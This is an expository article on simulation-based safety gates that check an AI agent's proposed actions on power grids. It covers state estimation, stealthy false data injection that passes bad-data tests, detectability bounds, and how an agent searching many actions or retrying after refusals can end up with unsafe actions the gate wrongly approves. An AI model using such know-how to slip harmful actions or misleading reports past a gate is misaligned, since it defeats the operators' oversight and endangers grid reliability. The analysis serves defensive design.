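# Can an AI agent's harmful actions pass a simulation-based safety check? Evidence from power grid state estimation

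## How a grid's state is estimated and how a simulated check works

A simulation-based safety check predicts the effect of a proposed action on a system and approves the action if the predicted result stays within set limits. Engineers have begun to place such checks between AI agents and electric power grids. The agent, typically a large language model that can call software tools, proposes to open a line or change a generator's output, and separate software predicts the consequences before any equipment moves. That software relies on an estimate of the grid's state, built from meter readings and records. Power engineers have used such estimates since about 1970 and have studied closely how they can be wrong, including when someone alters the readings on purpose. Their findings bear on the wider question of whether an AI agent's harmful action or misleading report can pass a simulation-based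 check.

### What a control centre must know

A transmission grid consists of generators, lines, transformers and the substations where they meet. Engineers call each meeting point a bus. Control-room staff need to know the voltage at every bus, the power flowing through every line and transformer, and which equipment is in service, known as the topology. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) calls the topology "essentially the road map of the grid".

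Staff compare these quantities with limits. A line that carries too much power overheats, and protective equipment disconnects it. Its power then shifts to other lines, which may overload in turn, and a regional blackout can follow. Operators therefore need to know what would happen after the next failure as well as what is happening now. They use contingency analysis, in which software removes one piece of equipment at a time from a simulated grid and recalculates the flows. *Transmission Operator Workflows for Real-Time Reliability Studies* (Anderson, Kincic and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from a synthetic grid in which two parallel lines each carry about 70% of their limit while a third is out of service. An operator can work out mentally that losing one would push the other to about 140%, and the contingency software calculates 134.8%. For a territory the size of the western United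 States, a single run may cover more than 9,000 such cases.

North American rules require this kind of assessment every 30 minutes, and according to Anderson and colleagues most utilities run one every five minutes. *Real-time Assessments* (Calhoun and Thiry, 2021), a briefing for grid operators, reproduces the official definition, which covers both existing conditions and those that would follow a failure. The inputs include demand, generator output, equipment outages, the status of protection systems, and the ratings of lines and transformers. Some of these come from meters and change by the second, while others come from records that somebody has to keep correct.

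### Why meters alone do not suffice

Even a mid-sized operator collects thousands of measurements every few seconds, but these leave gaps because utilities meter only some of their equipment. Conventional meters also do not measure voltage angle, an important quantity that describes how far the alternating-current wave at one bus runs ahead of or behind the wave at another. The readings never quite agree, because each meter has a small error and the meters do not all take readings at the same instant.

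In the 1960s, disagreement between readings stopped engineers from calculating the grid's condition. *Monitoring and Optimization for Power Grids* (Giannakis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2013) describes how local staff read the instruments by hand and telephoned the figures to a control centre, where engineers entered them into the equations of circuit theory. The equations were "always infeasible", meaning that no set of voltages could satisfy every reading at once. Fred Schweppe of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and his colleagues proposed treating each reading as the true value plus some noise and looking for the condition of the grid that best fitted all the readings, instead of an exact solution.

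The software that does this is called a state estimator. Schweppe and Wildes (1970), in *Power System Static-State Estimation, Part I*, defined the state as the voltage magnitudes and angles at all the buses. With those voltages and the electrical properties of the network, one can calculate every current and power flow, even where there is no meter.

In symbols, the general model is

z = h(x) + e

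where z is the list of readings, x is the unknown state, and e is the list of errors. The function h contains the network model: given a state, it yields the readings that perfect meters would produce. If the relation is linear, a table of coefficients H takes its place, and the model becomes

z = Hx + e

Each row of H describes how one reading depends on the state. H comes from the operator's records of which lines exist, how they connect and what their electrical properties are. No meter measures H directly, so an error in the records becomes an error in it.

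Engineers model the physics of a grid in two ways. The DC model, named for its resemblance to a direct-current circuit, ignores line resistance, assumes that voltage angles differ only slightly between neighbouring buses, and sets every voltage magnitude to its nominal value. Real power then flows in proportion to differences in angle, so the equations are linear and quick to solve. The AC model includes resistance, varying voltage magnitudes and reactive power (the part of the flow that does no net work but affects voltage), so its equations are nonlinear. Software has to solve them by repeated approximation, which takes more computing and does not always reach an answer.

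With either model, the usual method of fitting is weighted least squares. The estimator searches for the state x that makes the following sum as small as possible, in the form that Kekatos, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *PSSE Redux*, give for independent errors:

J(x) = Σ (zᵢ − hᵢ(x))² / σᵢ²

Each term takes the gap between a reading and the value that the state implies, squares it, and divides by σᵢ², the variance of that meter's error. Precise meters therefore count for more. A meter with twice the typical error of another has a quarter of its weight. In the linear case the answer has a closed form, which Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, write as

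x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz

where x̂ is the estimated state and W is a diagonal table of the weights 1/σᵢ². In the nonlinear case the estimator replaces the curved equations with straight-line approximations around a first guess, solves those, and repeats from the improved guess.

### The residual and the bad-data test

Once the estimator has estimated the grid's state, it can calculate what each meter should have reported. The difference between the actual reading and the calculated one is the residual, r = z − Hx̂ in the linear model. Ordinary noise produces small residuals, but a broken meter usually produces larger ones because its reading conflicts with those of nearby meters.

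The bad-data test adds up the squared residuals, each divided by its meter's error variance, and raises an alarm if the sum exceeds a threshold. If the errors are independent and normally distributed and the model is right, the sum follows a chi-square distribution with m − n degrees of freedom, where m is the number of readings and n is the number of unknowns in the state. The operator sets the threshold by choosing an acceptable false-alarm rate. At a rate of 1%, noise alone sets off the alarm once in a hundred runs on average.

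The test depends on having spare readings, and there are m − n of them. With exactly as many independent readings as unknowns, the estimator fits every reading perfectly, including any wrong ones, so every residual is zero.

A shop with two tills illustrates the procedure. An assistant records the takings of each till and, separately, the combined total. The entries are 50, 30 and 86, each with noise of standard deviation 1. The state is two unknowns, the true takings of each till, and the "network model" is the rule that the total equals their sum. The entries break that rule because 50 and 30 add up to 80, not 86.

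| Entry | Recorded | Least-squares estimate | Residual | Squared residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Till A | 50 | 52 | −2 | 4 |
| Till B | 30 | 32 | −2 | 4 |
| Total | 86 | 84 | +2 | 4 |

Least squares spreads the discrepancy of 6 evenly over the three readings because they are equally precise. Each residual therefore has a magnitude of 2, and the squared residuals sum to 12. Three readings and two unknowns leave one degree of freedom, for which LibreTexts' *Table of Chi-square critical values* gives a 1% threshold of 6.63. The sum exceeds this threshold, so the test catches the error. Noise alone would produce a sum of 12 or more only about once in 1,900 sets of readings.

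In this example, the sum always equals the square of the discrepancy divided by three, so a discrepancy of 4 gives 5.33 and passes. The test has to tolerate errors of that size, or noise would keep triggering it. The alarm also doesn't identify which entry is wrong. The total may be 6 too high, but the figures would be the same if till A had really taken 56, or till B 36. All three residuals are the same size, and with only one spare reading, no calculation can tell which entry is wrong.

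On a grid with more spare readings, an estimator can often identify the bad reading too. The standard method scales each residual by the variation expected from noise, removes the reading with the largest scaled residual, and repeats the estimate until the test passes. *pandapower* (2017), an open-source program for modelling grids, uses this method. Its documentation notes that the chi-square test also raises an alarm when the network model does not fit the readings, even if every meter works. Similarly, if the shop had opened a third till that nobody had added to the accounts, three accurate entries could fail the check. Calhoun and Thiry asked control-room staff how an operator tells a data issue from a model issue.

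When the test raises no alarm, that shows only that the readings agree with one another and with the model to within the noise. An assistant who entered 56, 30 and 86 when the first till had taken 50 would cause no alarm, because the figures still add up. False data injection, the deliberate alteration of readings on their way to a state estimator, also causes no alarm whenever the altered readings remain consistent with the model.

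### How an action gate works

Grid operators already test their own plans by simulation. According to Anderson and colleagues, an operator who finds a problem identifies its cause, drafts a remedy, tests it on a saved copy of the current grid and against other possible failures, and submits it to a higher-level coordinator for approval. An action gate applies much the same routine to an AI agent. The gate runs outside the agent, simulates each proposed action, and then allows or blocks it.

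Rafy (2026), in *TwinGridShield*, sets out the steps for one such gate:

1. The agent proposes an action from a fixed list, such as opening a named line, changing a generator's output by a stated amount or cutting some demand. The agent has no credentials to operate equipment directly.
2. The gate checks the form of the proposal: whether the equipment exists, whether the numbers fall in the permitted range and whether any field is missing.
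3. The gate takes a read-only copy of the current estimated state.
4. It applies the action to that copy and calculates the resulting flows, here with the DC model.
5. It compares the result with the limits. The grid must remain in one piece, lines and generators must stay within their ratings, and cuts in demand must stay within a set allowance.
6. If the result meets every limit, the gate releases the command. Otherwise nothing happens to the grid, and a human operator or a separately certified controller receives the list of limits that the action would have broken.

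The gate approves a properly formed action a exactly when f̂(x̂, a) lies in S, where x̂ is the estimated state, f̂ is the simulation and S is the set of states that meet all the limits. The hats mark an estimate and a prediction, but safety depends on the real grid.

Other gates differ in the details. *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos, 2026) describes a digital twin of the Greek transmission grid, a simulation kept up to date with the grid's data, in which an operator must approve every action with side effects. The basic gate in *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026), formulated for local distribution grids, runs the bad-data test before it checks the simulated voltages, and it can set its threshold below the legal or technical limit to leave a safety margin.

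Xia measures two kinds of gate error. The unsafe-approval rate is the share of truly unsafe actions that the gate approves, and the false-rejection rate is the share of truly safe actions that it refuses. Either rate means little alone, since a gate that refused every action would never approve an unsafe one but would be useless. A wider margin generally lowers the unsafe-approval rate and raises the false-rejection rate.

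Rafy also proves that no released command takes the grid outside the limits the gate checks, provided that every command passes through the gate, the equipment carries out only released commands, and the simulation exactly predicts the quantities those limits refer to. Engineers can enforce the first two conditions through access control, but the third is an assumption about how accurately the grid is known. Rafy excludes incorrect measurements, outdated topology, missing limits and unmodelled behaviour from the guarantee, although those are the conditions under which one would most want it to hold. Xia makes the more general point that such a gate establishes that an action is safe if its representation of the grid is correct, but does not establish whether that representation is correct.

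### Three ways the check can fail

Suppose a line has a rating of 100 megawatts. The estimator calculates its present flow as 70 megawatts, and the simulation predicts that an action will add 20. The gate approves the action because the total, 90 megawatts, is below the rating. The approval can be wrong for different reasons, such as an error in the estimated flow or in the predicted increase.

The readings behind the estimate may be altered or faulty. If they have lowered the estimate and the line really carries 85, the action takes it to 105, even though the simulation calculated correctly from the estimate it was given. The agent will often have planned from the same estimate, in which case its agreement with the gate adds no information. Data or records that both rely on are shared evidence, and one error in them misleads both.

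The model may be wrong even when every reading is accurate. For example, the line's true rating may be 80, or the action may actually add 35 because the records show a switch as closed when it is open. The checker's model includes the limits as well as the network, and any difference between this model and the real system is called model mismatch. Wrong records can cause errors at two stages, because the estimator uses the network model to infer the present state and the simulation uses it again to predict the next one. Some mismatch comes from the method itself. The kind of contingency software that Anderson and colleagues describe compares only the settled states before and after an event, and assumes that the grid remains stable in between.

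Xia notes that malicious and accidental changes to a parameter leave the same evidence, so a gate has to handle both without distinguishing between them.

The remaining possibility is that a harmful action passes because of how the agent chose it. This can happen even when the readings have not been falsified and the model is good, with prediction errors that seldom matter for the actions operators normally take. An agent that compares thousands of candidate actions submits the one that scores best, and an action can score well because it is good or because the model understates its effect on some line. If the agent also learns from refusals and tries again, it may end up with an action that the gate wrongly approves. The gate's accuracy on routine requests is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on the agent's requests.

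This can happen without any intent to cause harm. If an agent is told to relieve congestion at the lowest cost, the gate may reject most of the cheap options. Those that remain may include both safe actions and unsafe ones that the simulation wrongly predicts to be safe. The gate approves both, and the agent may be unable to tell them apart. Language models can also overlook physical consequences, a weakness Rafy calls action blindness. For example, an agent may issue a correctly formed command but miss that it would cut off part of the network. Xia's basic gate applies the same test whether a request comes from a language model, a conventional optimisation program or a company that manages many small solar installations. It evaluates the action and the evidence, regardless of the proposer's motives.

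## What theory proves a consistency check cannot detect

Readings can pass the bad-data test and still produce a wrong estimate of the grid's state. Since 2009, researchers have proved which errors this kind of check must miss and, in some settings, how large those errors can be. Each result is a detectability bound, a proved limit on how well a detector can recognise a change of a given size. Some bounds apply only to tests of the residual, but others apply to every detector that receives the same data, so better software cannot remove them.

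### Errors that match another possible state

Liu and colleagues presented the best-known result in 2009 and extended it in 2011. Suppose that someone adds a list of changes, a, to the readings z. If z would have passed the bad-data test, then z + a also passes whenever

a = Hc

for some list of numbers c. Here Hc is the effect on every meter of moving the state by c. The altered readings are therefore the ones that the same meters, with the same noise, would have reported if the grid had really been in the state x + c.

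The proof is short. Least squares moves its estimate by exactly c, from x̂ to x̂ + c, so the new residual is

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

The added terms cancel, so the residual does not change. A stricter threshold does not help, because the altered readings set off the alarm exactly as often as the original ones would have. In this model, the size of the error c does not affect detection.

In the shop with two tills, c is a false increase of 6 in till A's takings. The model implies that the total also rises by 6.

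| Entry | True takings | Change | Reported | Least-squares estimate | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Till A | 50 | +6 | 56 | 56 | 0 |
| Till B | 30 | 0 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Total | 80 | +6 | 86 | 86 | 0 |

A false total of 86 set off the alarm when the entry for till A was 50, but it passes here because the entry for till A is wrong by the same amount. This is also true when the entries are noisy. If the honest entries had been 51, 30 and 80, the two tills would have added up to 1 more than the total, and they still do in the altered entries, 57, 30 and 86.

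Three entries can change in three independent ways. Two of these, higher takings at till A and higher takings at till B, each with the total raised to match, look exactly like real changes in trade. The test can detect only the third, a total that doesn't equal the sum. On a grid with m readings and n unknowns, the check can detect m − n independent kinds of change but not the other n. Extra meters raise m − n, so a false state has to be consistent across more readings, but someone who can alter every affected reading can still make any of the n undetectable kinds of change.

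Before 2009, engineers already had methods for finding several bad readings that were consistent with one another. But as Liu and colleagues point out, all of these methods relied on the size of the residual to detect that anything was wrong, so they could not detect errors that did not increase it. Engineers had also known since at least 1989 that some errors in the topology records leave no trace in the residual. The systematic study of how someone could exploit undetectable errors on purpose was new in 2009.

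### What the result assumes

Liu and colleagues stress that false data injection is hard for an attacker to carry out. The attacker has to know the current network, above all its topology, which changes often through planned maintenance and unexpected outages. Normally only the control centre has that information. The attacker must also be able to change the readings, either at the meters or on their way to the estimator, and many of the meters are in substations with controlled access. The theorem also assumes the linear DC model, which is inaccurate on a large grid, so changes calculated from it may have limited effect.

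Producing an undetectable error deliberately requires knowledge of the grid, but any change of the form Hc passes the check, whatever its cause. A single broken meter will almost never produce such a change if there are enough spare readings, though some accidents do. If a data feed freezes and keeps delivering the readings from an hour ago, those readings still agree with one another, and with the model too if the network has not changed, because they were correct when they were taken.

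The same applies to figures that are calculated rather than measured. Suppose an AI agent reports the state of the grid to an action gate, and calculates the flows with the same network model that the gate uses. The flows will be consistent whether or not the agent started from the right state, so passing a consistency check is little evidence that the report is accurate. An agent cannot give the gate a wrong state this way if it can change neither the readings nor the records and the gate takes its own copy of the estimated state.

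### The set of physically possible readings

In the AC model the curved function h takes the place of H, so no fixed table of coefficients gives the effect of moving the state by c. Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection*, describe the limit geometrically instead. They treat each complete set of readings as a point in a space with one dimension for every meter. Without noise, the meters could report only points of the form h(x), one for each state x. Together these points make up the set of physically possible readings:

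ℋ = { h(x) : x is a state of the grid }

For the shop, the space has three dimensions and the set is a plane on which the third coordinate equals the sum of the first two. For an AC grid, the set is curved.

The estimator looks for the point in this set nearest to the actual readings. If each axis is scaled by the noise of its meter, the sum of squared residuals is the squared distance between the readings and that point. The bad-data test therefore raises an alarm when the readings lie too far from the set, but it cannot detect movement along the set. Xiao and Weng state that a method of altering readings can go undetected only if the altered readings stay within the threshold distance at least as often as the test's design requires of unaltered readings, which is 99% of the time for a false-alarm rate of 1%.

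When the set of possible readings is curved, an attacker who wants to stay on it needs to know something about the system's present state as well as the network. Suppose one meter reports the current in a wire and another reports the heat the wire loses, in units where the heat is the square of the current. If the readings are 2 and 4, adding 1 to the current and 5 to the heat gives 3 and 9, which are also possible. But if the readings are 3 and 9, the same additions give 4 and 14, which a check can detect because a current of 4 would produce a heat loss of 16. In the linear model, by contrast, a change that is undetectable in one state is undetectable in every state.

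Xiao and Weng argue that the limit also covers newer detectors that learn from past data. Many of these compress the readings, reconstruct them and measure the reconstruction error, which is again a distance from a set of normal readings. Xiao and Weng treat detectors that follow a sequence of readings over time as a separate class. Their claim that the limit does not depend on the attacker's knowledge is geometrically correct, because a point's distance from the set is the same whoever chose the point. They use simulations to examine the separate question of how easily someone without the network model could find points on the set.

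### Systems that change over time

A power grid cannot jump from any state to any other, because its generators have inertia. Water and gas networks are also constrained, because tanks and pipes fill at limited rates. A detector that models these dynamics can compare each reading with earlier ones. *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo, 2012) shows what such a detector must still miss. The paper calls the bad-data test a static monitor, because the test treats each set of readings separately. It calls a detector that uses the equations of motion a dynamic monitor.

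Their criterion compares two histories of the system. Let y(x₀, u, t) be the output at time t if the system starts in state x₀ and someone applies an unauthorised input u, which may alter the physical process, the readings or both. The input is undetectable by a dynamic monitor exactly when there are two starting states x₁ and x₂ such that

y(x₁, u, t) = y(x₂, 0, t) at every time t

The right-hand side describes a history in which nobody interferes. If its output matches that of the left-hand side at all times, a detector that has only the output and the model has no basis for raising an alarm.

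A tank with one gauge shows how detection can depend on when an error begins. Water flows in at 2 litres a minute, and the true levels at one-minute intervals are 10, 12 and 14 litres. If the gauge starts reading 10 litres too high at the second reading, it shows 10, 22 and 24. A static monitor accepts each reading, but a dynamic monitor detects the error because the level appears to rise by 12 litres in one minute instead of 2. If the gauge is 10 litres too high from the start, it shows 20, 22 and 24. An accurate gauge would show the same readings for a tank that started with 20 litres, so the dynamic monitor cannot detect the error.

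Now suppose the tank also loses a tenth of its contents every minute. A constant overstatement would now be detectable, because a fuller tank would lose more water. To stay hidden, the overstatement has to shrink by a tenth every minute too, so it dies away on its own. In a system whose deviations grow by themselves, a hidden error of this kind can grow with them. What can stay hidden therefore depends on the system's physics as well as on the detector.

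Pasqualetti and colleagues prove that undetectable inputs exist, for a given set of altered quantities, exactly when the system has an invariant zero, a pattern in which the unauthorised input and the internal state change together while their combined effect on the output stays at zero. They also prove that a static monitor cannot detect any change to the physical process alone. If someone alters a generator's output and the meters report the result correctly, the readings still fit the network model. A dynamic monitor may detect the same change because the generator's motion does not match its commands and inertia. According to *Cyber-Physical Attacks in Power Networks* (2011), which applies this theory to electric grids, a dynamic detector outperforms a static one and may even need fewer measurements.

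A detector can also send test signals into the system and look for the response. This exposes someone who replays old recordings, because the recordings lack the response to the new signal. Test signals do not remove the worst case, because in a linear system the response is added to both histories in the equation above, so histories that matched before still match. Noise does not remove it either, since any change that is undetectable without noise is also undetectable with it, and noise can hide other changes as well.

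These proofs assume an attacker who knows the system completely. In their review, *Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems*, Anand, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) note that most of the literature makes this assumption. They defend it as a worst-case benchmark, although it may not describe real attackers. Proofs based on it establish limits on what a defender can guarantee, but don't estimate how often attackers would reach those limits.

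### Where the detector gets its data

Many papers define a stealthy change by reference to one type of detector. *Analysis, detection and control of secure and safe cyber-physical control systems* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2026) defines an undetectable change without reference to any detector, as one that leaves the data available at a given place identical to what they would have been without it. The paper distinguishes two places: the control station, which has the commands it sent and the readings that reached it, and the plant, which has the commands that actually arrived and the true outputs.

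They prove that a combination of altered commands and altered readings is undetectable from the control station exactly when the two alterations together fit the plant's model. For example, the tank's operator orders a valve to stay shut, but an altered command opens it. Altered gauge readings then show the level that a shut valve would have produced, which hides the exact effect of the altered command. Anand and colleagues cite this case, known as a covert attack, as provably undetectable when the attacker knows the whole system and has access to both the command and reading channels.

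Li and colleagues prove the reverse for data at the plant, where any alteration that affects the plant is detectable. A detector beside the tank that has a model of the controller's correct behavior can detect an order to open the valve that the true water level does not justify. The proof covers linear systems and assumes that the data at the plant are genuine, which may be hard to guarantee in practice. Even so, an alteration that is perfectly hidden in the control station's data can be detectable at the plant, so theorems about the station's data cannot settle whether a detector elsewhere would find it.

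Li and colleagues also describe alterations that have no effect on the physical process. False readings lead the controller to change its command, and altering the command on its way to the plant cancels that change. These alterations can still disturb the monitoring software at the control station and flood operators with false alarms, which may reduce production or trigger unnecessary protective action.

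### Checks that learn their model from data

The results so far assume that the detector has a correct model. Some newer controllers use no model and work directly from recorded inputs and outputs. Shinohara, Sandberg and Johansson (2026), in *Data-Driven Control from Poisoned Data*, prove a much more severe limit for these controllers. If even one output record is in unprotected storage, no detector can certify from the data alone that nobody has altered it.

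To see why, suppose a learning program receives a year of till entries in three columns and isn't told that the third is a total. In the honest records, the third column is always the sum of the first two, A + B. If someone has added a tenth of A to every total, it is always 1.1A + B. The program finds a regular rule in either case. The altered records are identical to the honest records of another shop whose third column is meant to be 1.1A + B, so a detector that accepts that shop's records must also accept these.

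Shinohara and colleagues point out that when the model is unknown, it does not help to know that only a few records are wrong, or how many. Spare readings are useful only if the detector has a model of how they should be related. With such a model, enough spare readings can make it possible to detect a limited number of false ones and even to identify them.

The proof has two consequences for control. Unprotected records add nothing to a controller that needs a worst-case guarantee, and nobody can certify a hard safety limit on a quantity whose records are unprotected. The second applies directly to an action gate that has learned its simulation from logs. If others could have changed the logs of a line's flow, the gate cannot use them to guarantee that the flow stays within its limit. The proof allows for arbitrary alterations, and the conclusion can be weakened by further assumptions, such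 as that a sufficiently long stretch of records is certainly clean.

### How much noise can hide

Many false changes are only partly hidden. They shift the readings slightly, and a detector has to test whether noise could explain the shift. A detection rate means little without its false-alarm rate, as with the two error rates of a gate.

The usual measure of how distinguishable two cases are is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. If p is the probability density of the altered readings and q that of the normal ones, it is

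D(p‖q) = ∫ p(s) log [p(s)/q(s)] ds

For each possible reading s, the logarithm measures how much more likely s is under p than under q. The divergence is the average of this logarithm when the readings come from p. It is zero only if the two distributions are identical, and the divergences of independent readings add up. Dong and Teixeira (2026), in *Stealthy bias injection attack detection based on Kullback-Leibler divergence*, give the formula for a constant bias in normally distributed noise. For a single residual, the divergence is half the square of the bias, where the bias is measured in standard deviations.

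A bias of half a standard deviation therefore has a divergence of 0.125 per reading. Suppose the detector tests for a bias in the correct direction and has a false-alarm rate of 1%. For one reading, the threshold is 2.33 standard deviations above the normal mean. The bias raises the average reading by 0.5, so noise must add another 1.83 to trigger an alarm, which happens about 3% of the time. The mean of 100 independent readings has a tenth of the noise, so its threshold is 0.233 standard deviations of a single reading. The bias is well above that threshold, and the detector raises an alarm more than 99% of the time.

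| Independent readings averaged | Total divergence | Detection rate at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 3.4% |
| 10 | 1.25 | 23% |
| 25 | 3.1 | 57% |
| 100 | 12.5 | 99.6% |

The average is the most powerful statistic for detecting a known shift in normal noise, so no other test of the same readings does better. *Attacks on Perception-Based Control Systems* (2022) includes a general inequality that holds for any distribution: a detector's detection rate minus its false-alarm rate cannot exceed √(1 − e^(−D)). For one reading of the biased meter, this limit is 34 percentage points. The exact maximum is about 20, so the limit is valid but well above what any detector can achieve.

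*Data-Injection Attacks in Stochastic Control Systems* (Bai, Pasqualetti and Gupta, 2017) uses divergence to calculate how much damage an attacker can do without being detected. In its model, a controller sends commands over a channel, and the attacker can replace the commands but cannot tamper with the sensors. The controller monitors the process with a Kalman filter, which predicts each new reading and uses the prediction error to correct its estimate. The controller can use any detector.

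They define two degrees of stealth. A change is strictly stealthy if no detector can do better than a random guess, which requires a divergence of zero. The weaker degree, ε-stealthy, allows evidence to build up slowly. A change is ε-stealthy if no detector that keeps its rate of missed changes below a fixed level can make its false-alarm rate fall faster than e^(−εk), where k is the number of readings. This requires the divergence per reading to be at most ε in the long run.

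Bai and colleagues then prove a ceiling on the damage, which they measure as the mean squared error of the filter's predictions, scaled by the normal variance of its prediction errors. An ε-stealthy change can increase this error by at most

N(δ − 1), where δ = 1 + 2ε/N + log δ and δ ≥ 1

N is the number of outputs. For a single output, the formula gives these values:

| ε (divergence per reading) | Ceiling on the extra error |
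|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 0.065 |
| 0.01 | 0.21 |
| 0.1 | 0.77 |
| 1 | 3.5 |

For large ε, the ceiling on damage rises roughly in proportion to ε. As ε approaches zero, the ceiling falls much more slowly, roughly with the square root of ε. Making a change a hundred times harder to detect, by reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.001, cuts the damage it can do by a factor of only about twelve. At ε = 0.01, a detector would need several hundred readings to bring its false-alarm rate down to 1%. In one broad class of systems, some changes reach the ceiling exactly, so the bound can't be tightened for that class. *Fundamental Stealthiness-Distortion Tradeoffs in Dynamical Systems under Injection Attacks* (2020) gives explicit formulas for the same kind of trade-off in terms of how the signals vary with frequency.

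The first row of the table seems to contradict Liu and colleagues. They found that errors of any size can be perfectly invisible, whereas Bai and colleagues found that a strictly stealthy change does no damage. The results differ because the assumptions do. Bai and colleagues assume that nobody tampers with the sensor readings, and they exclude systems with invariant zeros, which make perfectly hidden inputs possible in the theory of Pasqualetti and colleagues. Under these assumptions, every harmful command leaves some trace in the readings. Liu and colleagues let the attacker rewrite the readings. For an action gate, the integrity of its readings therefore matters more than the sophistication of its detector. The hidden error is limited if the readings are untampered and the model is correct, but it may be unlimited if someone can rewrite all the relevant readings.

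ε-stealthy changes do not stay hidden for ever. As *Attacks on Perception-Based Control Systems* points out, the definition lets the total divergence grow in proportion to time, so a patient detector may find the change in the end. That paper uses a stricter definition, in which even the best detector never improves on random guessing by more than ε however long it waits.

### When the model may be off by as much

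The advantage of averaging depends on knowing exactly what normal readings look like. Suppose errors in the checker's model shift the average residual by an unknown amount, up to half a standard deviation in either direction, which is the size of the bias in the example.

If the detector averages 100 readings and keeps its threshold of 0.233, a model error of 0.5 standard deviations will set off the alarm 99.6% of the time, even when nobody has altered the readings. To hold false alarms at 1% for every model error in the range, the threshold has to rise to 0.733. A deliberate bias of 0.5 with a perfect model then raises an alarm only 1% of the time. Averaging 10,000 readings lowers the threshold to 0.523, but the detection rate remains at 1%. The biased readings have the same distribution as unaltered readings with a model error of 0.5, so any test will raise an alarm equally often for both.

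Whether the detector catches the bias also depends on chance. If the model error has the same sign as the bias, the two add up to a full standard deviation and the detector almost always raises an alarm. It almost never does if the signs are opposite, because the two cancel. With enough readings, the detector is sure to catch a bias only if it exceeds one standard deviation, which is twice the largest possible model error.

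In *Fundamental limitations of sensitivity metrics for anomaly impact analysis in LTI systems*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) find the same factor of two in a more general setting. They call a fault undetectable if some permitted disturbance could mask it, meaning the residual is no larger with both present than with the disturbance alone. A fault can meet this condition when its effect on the residual is opposite to the disturbance's and up to twice as large.

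Radio engineers call a similar limit the SNR (signal-to-noise ratio) wall. Detecting a weak signal by measuring total power requires knowing how much of that power is noise. According to *SNR Wall for Cooperative Spectrum Sensing Using Generalized Energy Detector* (2017), if the noise level is known only to within an interval, signals below some strength cannot be detected however long the measurement lasts. *BCI-Walls* (2022), which applies the idea to recordings of brain activity, gives the wall as ρ − 1/ρ, where ρ expresses the uncertainty about the noise. If the noise could be higher or lower by a factor of 1.1, the signal needs about 19% of the noise's power to be detectable.

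In a power grid, the accuracy of the records therefore limits what the residual can reveal, however many meter readings are taken. More readings average out meter noise, but they do not correct an error in a line's recorded properties. Lowering the limit requires correcting the model or obtaining data that do not depend on it.

### What the bounds leave open

An undetectable error does not always cause harm. Liu and colleagues note that the effect depends on what people and software do with the estimate, and that experienced operators may notice something odd. At an action gate, the error causes harm only if it changes the gate's decision. In the earlier example, a line rated at 100 megawatts has an estimated flow of 70, and the action adds 20. If the simulation is right, approving the action is wrong only when the true flow is above 80, so a hidden error of 5 megawatts would make no difference.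 An error that overstates the flow, whatever its size, could at worst make the gate refuse a safe action.

The gate's designer can use a proved ceiling on hidden errors to set a safety margin. If no undetected error can lower the estimated flow by more than 8 megawatts, a margin of 8 megawatts covers all of them. Bai and colleagues' ceiling applies to a long-run average, so it would need further work before it could serve as a guarantee for a single decision. If an attacker can rewrite every relevant reading, the linear theory provides no ceiling and no margin is large enough.

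Each bound also applies only to a particular detector or set of data. Anand and colleagues define a stealthy change as one that keeps a given detector's output below its threshold, and they list half a dozen ways of calculating that output. Some use only the latest residual, while others add up small deviations over time, so a bias that passes the first kind can fail the second. Knowing in advance which states are likely can also help, and Liu and colleagues mention a detector by Kosut and others that uses this knowledge. In the shop, an owner who knew that till A never takes more than 52 on a Monday would question an entry of 56, even though the figures add up. Counting the cash in the till would show whether the entry was right. The theorem about the three entries does not apply to the count, because the count is independent evidence.

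A detectable error may still get past a gate. The bounds describe the best possible detector, but a real gate may use a much simpler one or have to give a result before enough readings have arrived. If a control centre receives a set of readings every four seconds, 100 sets take almost seven minutes. Detection takes longer if the errors in successive readings are not independent. A gate that runs its check once on the latest estimate has a 3% chance of detecting the bias in the example, even though a detector that used seven minutes of readings from the same meter would almost certainly find it.

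## Why searching over actions tends to find a checker's errors

An agent that compares many candidate actions can end up with one that the gate wrongly approves, even if nobody has altered the data. This selection effect occurs because actions that a checker overrates are more common among those it rates highly than among all candidates.

### The optimiser's curse and Goodhart's law

Decision analysts call the effect the optimiser's curse, after Smith and Winkler's *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). Suppose someone estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. Even if each estimate is right on average, the estimate for the chosen option will be too high on average.

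Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Let V be an option's estimated value and μ its true value. The chosen option has the highest estimate, so its V is at least as high as that of the truly best option, while its μ is no higher. Therefore

V(chosen) − μ(chosen) ≥ V(best) − μ(best)

The estimate for any fixed option is unbiased, so the right-hand side is zero on average. The left-hand side, the chooser's disappointment, is therefore zero or more on average.

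The notes also reproduce Smith and Winkler's figures for options of equal true value with independent, normally distributed errors. The average disappointment is 0.85 standard deviations of the error with three options and 1.54 with ten. It is smaller when the options' true values differ, because the best option then tends to be chosen for its true value. Smith and Winkler's *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) raised the figures for this case, for example from 0.22 to 0.54 for three options spaced one standard deviation apart.

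Smith and Winkler propose combining each estimate with a prior expectation, which pulls unusually good estimates back towards that expectation. This removes the bias if the prior is right, but Ben-Haim asks where the necessary probabilities would come from. A gate's designer would have to know how safe the agent's candidate actions usually are, which depends on the agent and the task.

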